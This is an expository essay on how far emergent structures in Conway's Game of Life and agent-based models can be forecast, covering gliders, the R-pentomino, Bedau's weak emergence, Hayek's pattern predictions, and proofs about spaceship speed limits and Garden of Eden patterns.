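# Emergent properties in cellular automata and multi-agent systems: which can be anticipated and which cannot

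## Cellular automata, agent-based models and five forecasting questions

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells change together under the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. John von Neumann devised the first one in the mid-twentieth century, at Stanislaw Ulam's suggestion, while trying to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, each following its own local rules, to show how the whole population behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to the 1970s and 1980s, when social scientists began to simulate segregation and cooperation, and ecologists took up much the same technique under another name.

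The rules of a cellular automaton or an agent-based model can fit on a page or two, yet both kinds of system produce large-scale structures that appear nowhere in those rules, such as shapes that crawl across a grid or traffic jams that drift backwards along a road. Such structures are usually called "emergent". They are a good test of forecasting because whoever runs the system has all its rules. Forecasts still fail, and Joshua Epstein, an early advocate of agent-based social science, wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* that "We get macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge". How badly forecasts fail depends on the structure and on what one wants to know about it.

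### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised and which Martin Gardner made famous in his *Scientific American* column in October 1970. The board is an endless grid of squares. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, which players call a generation or a tick:

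- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- every other cell is dead.

All cells update at once and without randomness, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same history. The microstate is the full list of live cells at one step. A macrostate is any property of the whole board that the microstate determines, such as the number of live cells.

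Conway wanted a game that would be hard to predict. According to Gardner (1983), in *Wheels, Life, and Other Mathematical Amusements*, Conway experimented for a long time before he found a rule under which some patterns seem to grow without limit, there is no simple proof that any pattern does, and some small patterns change for a long time before they settle.

Most tiny patterns are easy to work out. A single live cell, or any pair, dies at the first step. Four live cells in a square form a "block", which is a still life, a pattern that never changes. Each cell survives because it has three live neighbours, and no new cells come alive because no dead cell beside the block has more than two. Three live cells in a horizontal row form a "blinker", which is an oscillator, a pattern that repeats in place. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, the middle cell has two and survives,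 and the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three and come alive. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step.

A spaceship is a pattern that repeats in a shifted position, and the smallest is the five-cell glider. Its whole cycle fits in a four-by-four window (O is live, a dot is dead):

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
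. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Only two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours, one at the left of the glider's middle row and one directly under the middle of its bottom row, and both come alive. The remaining steps work the same way, with two deaths and two births each time. After the fourth step, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. The arrangement of live cells has moved, although the cells themselves cannot, and the rule contains no term for that arrangement.

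Players call a randomly filled starting patch of the board a soup. Its activity usually dies down after a while, leaving scattered small still lifes, oscillators and spaceships, which players call ash.

### Five cells and 1,103 generations

A soup is not needed to get a long and messy history. There are twelve ways to join five cells edge to edge, and Gardner's readers could settle eleven of them with counters on a board: five vanish before the fifth tick, two become a small still life called a loaf, and four turn into a set of four blinkers. The twelfth is the R-pentomino:

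```
. O O
O O .
. O .
```

Conway's group began to follow it by hand in 1969. Siobhan Roberts's biography of Conway, in a passage reproduced in LifeWiki's *Glider*, describes how hard it was to record even ten generations without error. Richard Guy, a visiting mathematician, had the tedious job of tracking the blinkers and other debris that broke away from the main action. At generation 69 he called the others over to see "a piece that's walking", which was the first glider anyone had observed.

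By the time of Gardner's column, Conway had tracked the pattern for 460 generations. It had left a lot of "miscellaneous junk" and had only a few active regions. He thought it "not at all obvious that it will continue indefinitely", but could not say whether or when it would stop. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan, at Case Western Reserve University, were the first to establish that it settles at generation 1,103.

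LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* gives the stages in between. The pattern splits in two at generation 27. A third glider escapes around generation 104, a fourth at 156, a fifth by 198, and the sixth and last not until 699. Several objects that look permanent do not last. An oscillator called a toad forms at generation 737 and another called a beacon at 744, and the surrounding activity destroys both within fifteen generations. Of the 116 live cells at the end, 30 belong to the six gliders, by then far away, and the other 86 make up eight blocks, four beehives (a six-cell still life), four blinkers, a boat, a loaf and a ship. "Settled" is used here as in *Conway's Conjecture*, a chapter of a Runestone Academy online textbook, to mean that everything left is still, oscillates, or is a glider that will never run into anything.

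### How agents differ from cells

Cells in Life stay in place and all obey the same rule, whereas agents may move, differ from one another, remember what has happened to them and act partly at random. They can represent people, firms or microbes, and their rules can be as specific as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels", an example from Axtell and Farmer's *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. Epstein's *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) lists what such models typically share: a varied population, no central controller, an explicit space or network in which agents meet their neighbours, and agents with only local information and limited powers of calculation. The behaviour of the whole comes from running the model, not from an equation written for it.

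Cellular automata and agent-based models overlap. Utrecht University's *Agent-based models* treats a cellular automaton as the special case in which the agents cannot move, and some automata have random rules or cells that differ from one another. The extra freedoms of agent-based models still matter for forecasting because each one enlarges the microstate. A Life pattern can be restarted from a list of its live cells, but restarting an agent-based model requires every agent's position, traits and memories, as well as the state of the random-number generator. Given this information, the model is as deterministic as Life. Axtell and Farmer point out that the same initial condition and random seed (the number that starts the generator) always give the same run.

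### Five questions to ask of any structure

"Was it predictable?" runs together several questions that can have different answers, even for something as simple as a glider.

1. **Can it occur?** For the glider, yes. The four-step trace above is a complete proof, and anyone could have written it down on the day Conway fixed the rule, given the idea of trying those five cells.
2. **Will it occur?** That depends on the start. A lone block or blinker will never produce a glider. The R-pentomino produces six that escape.
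3. **How often does it occur?** This question needs a whole class of starts, such as all soups of a certain size and density. The usual way to answer it is to run a great many and count. In Catagolue, a public census of the objects that turn up in such runs, the glider ranks fourth, according to LifeWiki.
4. **When does it occur?** From the R-pentomino, the first comes at generation 69, which Guy learned by being there.
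5. **Where does it occur, or which unit does it involve?** On which diagonal, and heading which way? Here too the group found out by working through the generations.

Answering one of these questions only sometimes answers the others. If we know when a glider will appear, we also know that it will and that it can. But we can know the census frequency of gliders without knowing when or where the next one will appear, and we can't infer that frequency from a proof that gliders are possible.

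The answers also depend on when in a run one asks the questions. Before generation 69, nobody in Cambridge could have predicted the first glider's path. Once the glider is clear of the debris, its path is easy to predict. It moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so 400 generations later it will be exactly 100 cells further along its diagonal, provided the way ahead is empty. Gardner describes a starting pattern of five short rows, five cells each with single gaps between them, which has produced eight gliders and eight blinkers by generation 66. Twenty generations later, the gliders have collided in pairs and turned into eight blocks.

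The fifth question has two forms, "where" and "which", because agents can move and differ from one another. A Life cell has no identity beyond its place on the grid, so for cells the two forms are the same question. When a crowd leaves a room by one door, anyone can predict that somebody will be last out, and that this person will be standing near the door at the time, without knowing who it will be. "Last out" is a role, like leader or parasite, meaning a place in a pattern of interaction that different units could fill.

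### Three reasons why a forecast fails

Sometimes the forecaster lacks part of the starting data. Conway worked out what happens to a single straight row of live cells for every length up to twenty, and the results follow no visible order. A row of 14 or 15 cells vanishes, a row of 16 ends as eight blinkers, and a row of 17 ends as four blocks. Someone who knows only that the row has between 14 and 17 cells therefore cannot say whether anything will be left, although the rule is simple and the calculation short. Noise is also a form of missing data. In a simulation it comes from a random seed, and anyone who has the seed can repeat the run exactly. A real street or market has no such seed, so the best available forecast may be a set of probabilities.

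Even with complete data, there may be no quicker way to forecast a system's behavior than to run it. Some Life patterns do allow a shortcut. A diagonal chain of live cells loses the cell at each end at every tick, and no cells are born beside it, so we can calculate that a chain of 1,000 will disappear at tick 500 without running it. Conway knew the rule and all five starting cells of the R-pentomino, but after 460 generations he still had no comparable shortcut. Runestone Academy's *Emergence*, from the same textbook, describes scientific laws as often being shortcuts of this sort. It explains that with a formula, forecasting the distant future can take no more work than forecasting tomorrow, whereas a simulation takes more work the further ahead it runs. Stephen Wolfram calls the lack of any substantial shortcut computational irreducibility, and Mark Bedau uses the term "weak emergence"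 for large-scale properties that can be derived only by simulation. The R-pentomino illustrates irreducibility but does not prove it, because a quicker method could exist even though nobody had one in 1970.

The remaining reason is that nobody can forecast a kind of structure that nobody has yet conceived of, however much data or computing time they have. Before that day in 1969, Conway's group had everything needed to derive the glider in four steps, but no one had tried. Roberts writes, though, that they were hoping to come upon some stream of information, so they had a use in mind for a moving object before they found one. Physics has cases on a larger scale. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, separates three things that people mean by predicting an emergent property: whether it can be calculated from the parts alone, whether anyone did predict it before its discovery, and whether the system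 is too sensitive to its starting state to forecast. His answer to the second question is mostly no, since experimenters found superconductivity and most other new states of matter without a prediction to guide them, although theorists already had the laws that the microscopic parts obey.

Observers can also fail to recognize a structure when it appears on screen. Between generations 774 and 791, the R-pentomino's debris contains a pattern now called a queen bee, which is the working part of the first glider gun. A glider gun is a stationary pattern that emits gliders forever. LifeWiki records that a group at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory noticed the queen bee, but they were unsure what they had seen and their software was clumsy, so the gun was not discovered until later.

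## What "emergent" means when the rule is fully known

The rule produces everything that happens on a Life board, so calling a glider or a spray of debris "emergent" cannot mean that the rule didn't produce it. Philosophers have proposed several other definitions, which differ in which of Life's structures count as emergent. These differences matter for forecasting because some definitions concern how much work a forecast takes and others concern what the forecaster expected.

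### Weak emergence

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed the definition that later writers have mostly debated. A macrostate is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's microdynamic and external conditions, but only by simulation.

The microdynamic is the rule for how the parts change, which in Life is the rule for births and deaths. The macrostate must be structural, meaning it consists only of the states of the parts.

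External conditions are whatever the rule does not supply. In a closed system without chance, such as Life, the only external condition is the starting state. In an open system, external conditions also include everything that comes in from outside, and if the rule involves chance, they include every chance outcome. Bedau can therefore apply the definition to an agent-based model with many random outcomes by treating the complete list of those outcomes as part of the input. He concedes that where nobody could have such a list, emergent states are predictable only "in principle".

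Deriving a macrostate by simulation means applying the microdynamic step after step, feeding in external conditions as they arise, and checking whether the macrostate has appeared. Bedau's 2003 follow-up, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, describes Spreading Life, an automaton that doesn't need to be simulated. A dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die, so a single live cell grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t ticks. Because we can work out the board at tick 1,000,000 without running the automaton, nothing about that square is weakly emergent.

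By contrast, the only known way to find out whether the R-pentomino would grow forever was to run it, so Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

Bedau insists that the definition concerns which derivations exist, not which ones anyone knows, just as a proof can exist before any mathematician has found it. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting the R-pentomino's fate, we would learn that this fate had never been weakly emergent. The definition also doesn't depend on how fast anyone can calculate. Bedau imagines a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Its answers might look instantaneous, but it would still have to go through all the steps.

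This objectivity makes it very hard to show that a given macrostate qualifies. Bedau knows of no proof that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut, and allows that there may not be one. He replies that claims that no shortcut exists can still have plenty of empirical support. That seems fair for Life in general, where people have looked for shortcuts for decades. The argument is weaker for any single pattern, since few people look for a quicker way to get an answer they already have.

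### Strong emergence

The older and bolder idea is that some properties of a whole do not follow from its parts at all. David Chalmers's definition, quoted in *Two concepts of emergence* (2020), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when it arises from a lower level but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths at that level. Nothing that happens on a Life board at a given tick is strongly emergent, because we can deduce it by running the rule.

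In 1997, Bedau criticized the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's version, which adds a claim about causes. O'Connor says an emergent property depends on the parts, belongs to none of them, and has a direct "downward" influence on their behavior, beyond their effects on one another. For Life to contain such a property, some cells would have to depart from the birth-and-death rule because they belonged to a glider.

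Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic". By definition, the extra influence is not the sum of what the parts do, so its source is unexplained. He also thinks science has no use for it, and notes that the recent philosophical papers he surveyed all cited the same work by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of it about 25 years old at the time. In 2003 he added an argument from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim that large-scale and small-scale causes would be rival explanations for the same small-scale events, and that the small-scale causes would always take precedence.

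None of this shows that strong emergence is impossible, and Bedau leaves open that consciousness might be a case of it. A shortage of citations is a rather indirect argument against it. But the matter is simple for cellular automata and agent-based models, because somebody wrote the program and nothing outside it moves the cells or the agents.

### A law about gliders

Bedau's most useful example for forecasting is the property of quickly spawning a glider, which he calls G. To make this exact, he suggests that a starting pattern has G if a glider appears within a hundred steps and survives for at least twelve steps (three of its cycles).

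We can tell whether some patterns have G without running them. A lone glider does. An empty board doesn't, and neither does a completely full one, where every cell has eight live neighbours and dies at once. Blocks and blinkers scattered far apart also lack G, since each behaves as it would alone. Bedau's list also includes a board split vertically down the middle, with one half live and the other dead. Its rows are all identical, and the rule treats all rows alike, so they stay identical forever. A glider can never form there because its rows differ.

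Most patterns have no such shortcut. Of two random fields that Bedau prints, one has produced no glider by step 115, while in the other a glider is coming out of the debris by step 26. The R-pentomino has G because its first glider appears at generation 69 and escapes. It would lack G if Bedau had set the limit at sixty steps, and nobody knows how to tell either fact by inspecting the five starting cells.

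G nevertheless obeys a law. If we fill many fields at random and run each for a hundred steps, the proportion with G approaches a fixed number. Bedau writes this as prob(X is G) = k, where X is any random field. He gives no value for k, saying only that most random fields have G. An estimate of k from n fields has a standard error of √(k(1 − k)/n), so 10,000 runs are enough to estimate k to within about one percentage point.

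The value of k depends on the size of the field and the density of live cells. On an endless random board G is certain, because a glider with a wide empty margin around it will occur somewhere by chance. For a ten-by-ten patch on an otherwise empty board, with each cell equally likely to be live or dead, k is the fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible fillings that have G. The rule determines this fraction, but finding it exactly could mean running about 10³⁰ patterns, so in practice people estimate it by sampling. Bedau extends his definition to such cases and calls a law weakly emergent when nobody can derive it without simulating many starting states.

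So a property can be predictable across many cases even when it can't be derived for any one of them. Someone who knows k can predict how many of the next thousand fields will produce a glider, to within about thirty, but not which ones.

Other aggregate laws come close to having no exceptions. Bedau tried two small changes to Life's rule. In "3-3 Life", a live cell survives only with exactly three live neighbours, and random starts quickly shrink to a few isolated still lifes and oscillators. In "2-2 Life", births and survival both require exactly two, and nearly every start turns into a chaotic "slime" that spreads across the board. Someone still has to run a pattern to find out exactly which still lifes or what slime it produces. Bedau learned both laws by watching, and he compares this to knowing that a rock can break a window. He states that 3-3 Life collapses from every start, but no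 amount of watching could establish that, and random samples are little guide to patterns that somebody has built on purpose.

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found a similar gap between measuring a law and deriving it. Simple models of Life that use only board-wide averages predicted its large-scale properties well once he had fitted them to simulation data. A model that tried to derive the same properties from the cell rule failed badly, as did one at an intermediate scale. The cell rule does produce these properties, since the data for the successful models came from running it. The results therefore don't establish strong emergence, though the paper's title suggests it. They show that one attempt to predict the properties without running the rule failed.

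### How much simulation, and of what

Bedau's definition has two categories, and the R-pentomino does not fit neatly into either. Proving that it will never grow again takes a simulation of 1,103 steps, followed by a short argument that everything left is still, oscillating or moving away, and will continue that way. The simulation alone is not enough, because any run is finite. Deriving the path of a lone glider also takes a simulation and an argument, but the simulation is only four steps long.

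This makes it natural to treat emergence as a matter of degree. In 2008, the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact. The glider's path would then score near the bottom and the R-pentomino's end much higher. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, calls this the most precise formal definition of amounts of weak emergence that he knows, though he does not commit to any measure. The score presumably depends on which other kinds of reasoning are allowed alongside simulation, so the ranking may be more reliable than the numbers. Treating emergence as a matter of degree is still more useful to a forecaster, because it indicates how much simulation a forecast needs.

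In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain raises a different objection, that the definition lets in noise. Suppose an automaton turns one random-looking board into another, and nobody can derive the second without running the automaton. The second board is then weakly emergent, although it has no structure worth explaining. Berenstain takes the case from Paul Humphreys, who also describes an ordered board that decays into a random-looking one. She would also require the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than its bitmap, the list of which cells are live and which are dead.

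Berenstain illustrates this with a twelve-by-twelve grid that has 28 black cells. A bitmap of the grid takes 144 bits. She says that listing the black cells, with all others white by default, takes 29 bits, but that is too few, since picking out just one cell among 144 takes more than seven bits. The shortest code for choosing 28 cells out of 144 needs about 99 bits, plus a few more to state the number 28. That is still well below 144, so her point about the grid holds.

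The bigger problem is that the requirement excludes very little. Berenstain measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the pattern. "Run these five cells for 500 generations" exactly describes the R-pentomino's debris at generation 500, even though the debris looks disorderly. Any board that grows from a simple start has a similarly short description, so the ordered start that decays into apparent noise still counts as weakly emergent. To exclude that case, the definition would also have to require that the pattern be quick to compute from its description, and it would then depend on how much computing counts as quick.

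Berenstain is also answering Jessica Wilson, who argues that underivability is a fact about knowledge, not about what exists. She replies that some failures of derivation do reflect the thing itself. For example, Gödel's theorem shows that no consistent, mechanically listable set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, and this limit does not come from the weakness of human minds. Bedau argues similarly in his 2008 paper, locating the complexity in the network of small-scale causes. Other critics argue that computational irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability once approximate forecasts are good enough.

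### Whether a glider is a thing

A glider is just five live cells on each tick, and twelve ticks later it occupies none of the cells it started with. One could conclude that only the cells exist and that "glider" is a convenient way of talking about them.

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns", which Berenstain discusses at length, takes a middle position based on compression. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bitmap. A glider easily meets this test. Recording 400 ticks of its flight cell by cell requires 2,005 positions, five for the starting board and five for each tick. "A glider, here, heading down and to the right" gives one position and one direction, from which anyone who knows how gliders move can recover all 2,005. The short description also extends to ticks that nobody has recorded. Dennett makes the link with forecasting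 explicit: "Where utter randomness or patternlessness prevails, nothing is predictable".

Observers may tolerate different amounts of error in a description. One might accept "a stream of gliders going south-east" despite a few stray cells, while another wants every cell right. Dennett holds that the choice between these descriptions can depend only on the observers' purposes. Berenstain objects that this reduces real patterns to useful ways of talking. She prefers a stricter test from James Ladyman and Don Ross, who require that a pattern be projectible, meaning that it holds for cases not yet observed, and that it carry information other patterns do not already supply. They give the example of the stock market, where any number of curves can be drawn through past prices and an analyst wants to know which of them will continue.

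The glider also meets the stricter test, at least until it runs into something. The combination "this glider and that distant block" fails, because it supports no forecast beyond those that the glider and the block support separately. Whether things that pass deserve to be called objects does not affect any forecast. The cells cause everything that happens, but an observer who tracked only cells would miss an easy prediction.

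### Surprise, and the charge that the word is empty

Some definitions make emergence depend on the observer. In 1999, Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test with three parts: design, observation and surprise. A designer describes the local interactions in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the overall behaviour in another. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. Chalmers's weak emergence is similar, since it requires truths about the phenomenon to be unexpected given the low-level principles.

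Bedau sets aside the surprise view, which picks out structures nobody had thought of, because he wants an objective notion. His definition picks out outcomes that have no shortcut and can only be found by running the system. The two tests give different results in Life. The glider was a surprise in 1969, yet four steps on paper are enough to derive its motion. Experienced players have seen blocks and blinkers many times, so the exact ash of a random soup doesn't surprise them, yet nobody can derive it without running the soup.

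Surprise also wears off, so if it were the criterion, the glider would have been emergent for Conway's group but would have stopped being emergent for anyone who had read about it. *Emergent Properties*, a page from an online notebook, points out that people usually invent a small-scale theory to explain a large-scale phenomenon they have already seen, so a definition based on failure to foresee would make emergence an accident of what they noticed first. The surprise test therefore looks like a poor definition, although it does record whether anyone predicted the phenomenon before seeing it.

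In "The Futility of Emergence", which *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence* dates to 26 August 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to offering emergence as an explanation. Yudkowsky accepts "emerges from", like "arises from", when a specific model follows. But people who hear only that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon know no more about it than before. When a reader suggested superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too.

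Bedau's definition has this feature. He says that in most patterns that lack G, lacking it is as weakly emergent as having it. He also grants that a knife's ability to slice bread may qualify, and that weak emergence is the rule. So Yudkowsky is right that the label does not explain why one field spawns a glider and another doesn't, which only the step-by-step history can explain. But the label still has content, because calling an outcome weakly emergent means claiming that nobody will find a shortcut to it, and a single shortcut would disprove that. The claim is false of Spreading Life, for example.

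### Hayek's pattern predictions

The economist Friedrich Hayek was more interested in what one can still forecast when the details cannot be known. In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), he objected that discussions of scientific method had taken classical physics as their model for everything. People who use that model tend to count only precise statements as predictions. Hayek says that forecasting that the moon will be full at a stated second tomorrow differs only in degree from forecasting that it will not be full tomorrow (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

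Hayek's 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" develops this into the idea of pattern prediction. An equation with its variables left blank describes a class of patterns, and filling in the numbers picks out one member. Hayek thought economists would never be able to fill in most of the numbers. The equations of general equilibrium theory relate all prices and quantities to one another and would yield every price given complete data, but the theory's founders knew that nobody could collect such data. Economists can therefore predict only the kind of order that will appear if certain general conditions hold. Hayek's favourite example was Darwin's theory of natural selection, which describes a general pattern whose details we can never fill in.

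Such forecasts remain falsifiable because they rule out some outcomes. "Random starts in 3-3 Life collapse to still lifes and oscillators" doesn't specify which still lifes will appear, but one random start that kept growing would refute it. Such forecasts do lose some testability. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science, preferred simple theories because fewer measurements can refute them. Moldoveanu, in *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, reads Hayek as asking scientists to accept less testability in exchange for insight into complex systems, but doubts that they always have to. A theory of patterns can make sharp predictions about large-scale quantities, such as where the boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour lies. Bedau's k is a quantity of this sort, which can be made as precise as one likes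 but doesn't describe any individual field.

Bedau's 1997 paper gives an example from an agent-based model, though he does not use Hayek's term. In Norman Packard's model, agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they act on what they sense. Earlier runs with fixed mutation rates had shown a transition between frozen and disordered gene pools at rates of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 100, and populations did best at rates around or just below it. Bedau and a colleague, R. Seymour, then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. If the transition was the best balance between keeping good strategies and trying new ones, evolution should drive the rates towards it. The forecast didn't cover individual agents or exact timing, but it could easily have failed. The rates did move towards the transition, while in control runs without selection on that gene they drifted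 with no clear direction. When the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell, as the hypothesis also implied.

Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, argues that Hayek focused on the data problem, in which the theory is complete but nobody can fill in the values, and left out a theory problem that his own account of complex systems implies. In the theory problem, the equations lack variables or connections that matter, so more data would not help. Someone forecasting a market might need parts of psychology and history that no economist has put into the model, or that no discipline has discovered.

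Scheall puts predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for one that rules out every event but one. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction, which falls somewhere in between. Removing variables from the theory gives a partial pattern prediction, which lacks parts of the pattern itself, and removing enough of them leaves nothing of interest. No general rule determines whether a complete theory with no data ranks above a partial theory with full data. Scheall largely defends Hayek on falsifiability. Any prediction above 0 rules out some event, and observing that event counts against the theory, although a determined defender can always blame a faulty measurement or a missing variable.

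In Life, the theory is complete, and for a chosen starting pattern, so are the data. Hayek held that having both makes precise prediction possible, but this is true of the R-pentomino only in the sense that one can run it. He recognized limits on calculation, and Lewis (2017) finds that his main argument against reductionism in psychology was computational. But he presented pattern prediction as a way to deal with missing data. Bedau's k shows that it also works when no data are missing and the only obstacle is the length of the calculation.

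## What the rule alone allows, forbids and guarantees

Bedau's law that 3-3 Life collapses is based on observing it run. Some facts about Life itself are more certain because people have derived them from the rule, so they hold for every starting pattern, including those nobody will ever run.

### Speed limits and symmetry

A cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so no change can spread faster than one cell per tick. Players call this speed c, after the speed of light. A cell's state after t ticks depends only on the starting states of the cells in a square centred on it, 2t + 1 cells on a side.

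Spaceships in empty space are a good deal slower. Conway proved in 1970 that none can beat c/4 diagonally or c/2 along a row or column. Johnston (2009), in *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata*, sets out the proof. Suppose that every live cell of a pattern lies on the diagonal from A to E or to the lower left of it:

```
A . . . .
* B U X .
* J C V .
* * K D .
* * * * E
```

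X cannot be alive two ticks later. Of its neighbours, only C, U and V can be alive after one tick, and X needs all three. U has only three neighbours that can be alive at the start, B, C and J, and it needs all of them to be born. V likewise needs C, D and K. But if B, D, J and K are all alive at the start, C has at least four live neighbours and dies on the first tick, so C, U and V cannot all be alive after it.

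A pattern's front can therefore advance by at most one diagonal line every two ticks. Moving one cell diagonally crosses two lines, so it takes at least four ticks. Moving one cell straight up or sideways crosses only one, so it takes at least two. In general, a ship that moves m cells across and n cells up needs at least 2(m + n) ticks (LifeWiki). The glider reaches the diagonal limit, and the slightly larger lightweight spaceship reaches the straight-line limit by moving two cells every four ticks.

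The argument works for any finite pattern in empty space, so it also sets a minimum time for a pattern to affect a distant cell. Nothing that comes out of a small pattern can reach a cell 1,000 columns away in the same row in much less than 2,000 ticks, whatever the pattern turns into. This limit doesn't hold if the space isn't empty. Players have built "lightspeed wires", which are prepared backgrounds through which a signal travels at c.

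Johnston points out that the proof uses only a small part of Life's rule, namely that cells are born with three live neighbours but not fewer, and that live cells die with four or five. It therefore covers 4,096 related rules. Some of these have no spaceships. For instance, if live cells survive with zero, one, two or three neighbours, a ship's trailing edge can never die, so no pattern can move away and leave its old position empty.

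Symmetry gives another guarantee. The rule counts live neighbours regardless of their positions, so starting from a pattern's mirror image produces the mirror image of its history. A pattern that is its own mirror image must therefore stay that way, and the same goes for rotations. No glider is its own mirror image, so every glider that escapes from a mirror-symmetric start has a mirror-image partner, and the total is even. Gardner's start of five short rows has two mirror axes, so its glider count must be a multiple of four, and it was eight. Patterns can also gain symmetry, as when three cells in an L turn into a block on the first tick.

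### Patterns that nothing can produce

Every Life board has exactly one successor, but it may have many predecessors or none. An orphan is a finite arrangement of live and dead cells that no board can produce on the next tick. A board that contains an orphan can therefore only be a starting state. Such a board is called a Garden of Eden, a name John Tukey came up with years before Life existed.

According to LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden*, players knew from the beginning that Life has orphans, because Edward Moore had already proved that a wide class of automata must have them. The proof for Life works by counting. It starts with two five-by-five blocks, one with every cell dead and the other with only the centre alive. The lone cell dies, and no cell beside it is born, because each has only one live neighbour. Both blocks therefore lead to the same next board if their surroundings are the same.

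Now divide a square of 5n by 5n cells into n² such blocks. Each block has 2²⁵ possible fillings, but we can leave out the one with a lone central cell, because swapping it for the empty block never changes the outcome. That leaves at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(n²) different outcomes. The square determines the next state of all its cells except the outermost ring, which also has neighbours outside. The inner square has sides of 5n − 2, so it has 2^((5n − 2)²) possible patterns. Some of these must be orphans if

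```
(2^25 − 1)^(n²)  <  2^((5n − 2)²)
```

Taking logarithms to base 2 shows when this happens. The left side becomes about 25n² − 4.3 × 10⁻⁸n², because one redundant filling is left out for each of the n² blocks. The right side becomes 25n² − (20n − 4), because the outermost ring has 20n − 4 cells. The reduction on the left grows in proportion to n² and the one on the right roughly in proportion to n, so the left side becomes the smaller one once n passes about 465 million, when the square is some 2.3 billion cells wide.

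A different choice of blocks gives a far smaller square. In the mailing-list thread *Request for example elementary non-constructive proofs with "witnesses"*, Wechsler (2011) describes a version he remembers Conway sketching in a talk around 1972. It cuts a 42-by-42 square into 196 three-by-three blocks and considers only outcomes in which the centre of every block is alive one step later. Of the 512 ways to fill a block, 140 produce a live centre, so at most 140¹⁹⁶ fillings of the square qualify, or about 2¹³⁹⁷. The inner 40-by-40 square has 1,600 cells, and fixing the 196 centres leaves 1,404 free. That makes 2¹⁴⁰⁴ possible patterns, at least 99% of which must be orphans.

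Neither count identifies a single orphan. Another contributor to the thread suggested making a Garden of Eden by laying out every pattern of the given size on one enormous board, since some part of that board must be an orphan. Roger Banks and colleagues at MIT found a more practical Garden of Eden in 1971, with 226 live cells in a 33-by-9 rectangle. The smallest orphan listed in *Garden of Eden / Orphan* (Flammenkamp, 2017) is Steven Eker's, which specifies 88 cells, live and dead together. Computer searches have ruled out any Garden of Eden whose live cells fit in a seven-by-seven square.

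A finite check can always determine whether a particular arrangement is an orphan, by trying every filling of its area plus a one-cell border. Salo and Törmä (2019) proved in *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* that a finite check can also determine whether a finite pattern on an otherwise empty board has a predecessor, even though that predecessor might have infinitely many live cells. If a rectangle containing the pattern has a predecessor when surrounded by four layers of dead cells, then the whole board has one too.

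### A still life that was always there

In 1972 Conway offered $50 for the answer to another question about the past, quoted in LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*. He asked whether there is a stable pattern "whose only father is itself", not counting debris that fades some distance away. He returned to it in a 1992 letter, asking for a "Godlike still-life" that could only have existed for all time.

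Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found a still life that contains such a part. They searched for agars (patterns that repeat across the whole plane) that have no predecessor but themselves, and then examined finite patches of them. One patch, which fits in a 22-by-28 rectangle, can be on the board at some tick only if it was in the same place one tick earlier, and therefore at every tick back to the start.

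Anyone can check this with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. Here the conditions describe a board that differs from the patch somewhere within the patch's area but still produces the patch on the next tick. The solver shows that no such board exists.

With a suitable border, the patch becomes part of a finite still life. In *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled*, Goucher (2022) reports that the first version had 374 live cells and that Oscar Cunningham soon cut this to 306 and proved that no border for that patch gives a lower total. Searchers later found other self-forcing patches, and LifeWiki lists a 154-cell still life from April 2025.

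Nothing else on a Life board can turn into this still life. Random debris will not settle into it, and gliders cannot build it, although Goucher notes that they can build every still life of up to 20 cells. If something disturbs it, it can never re-form. Like an orphan, it has to be on the board from the start, but it can last forever, whereas an orphan is gone after one step.

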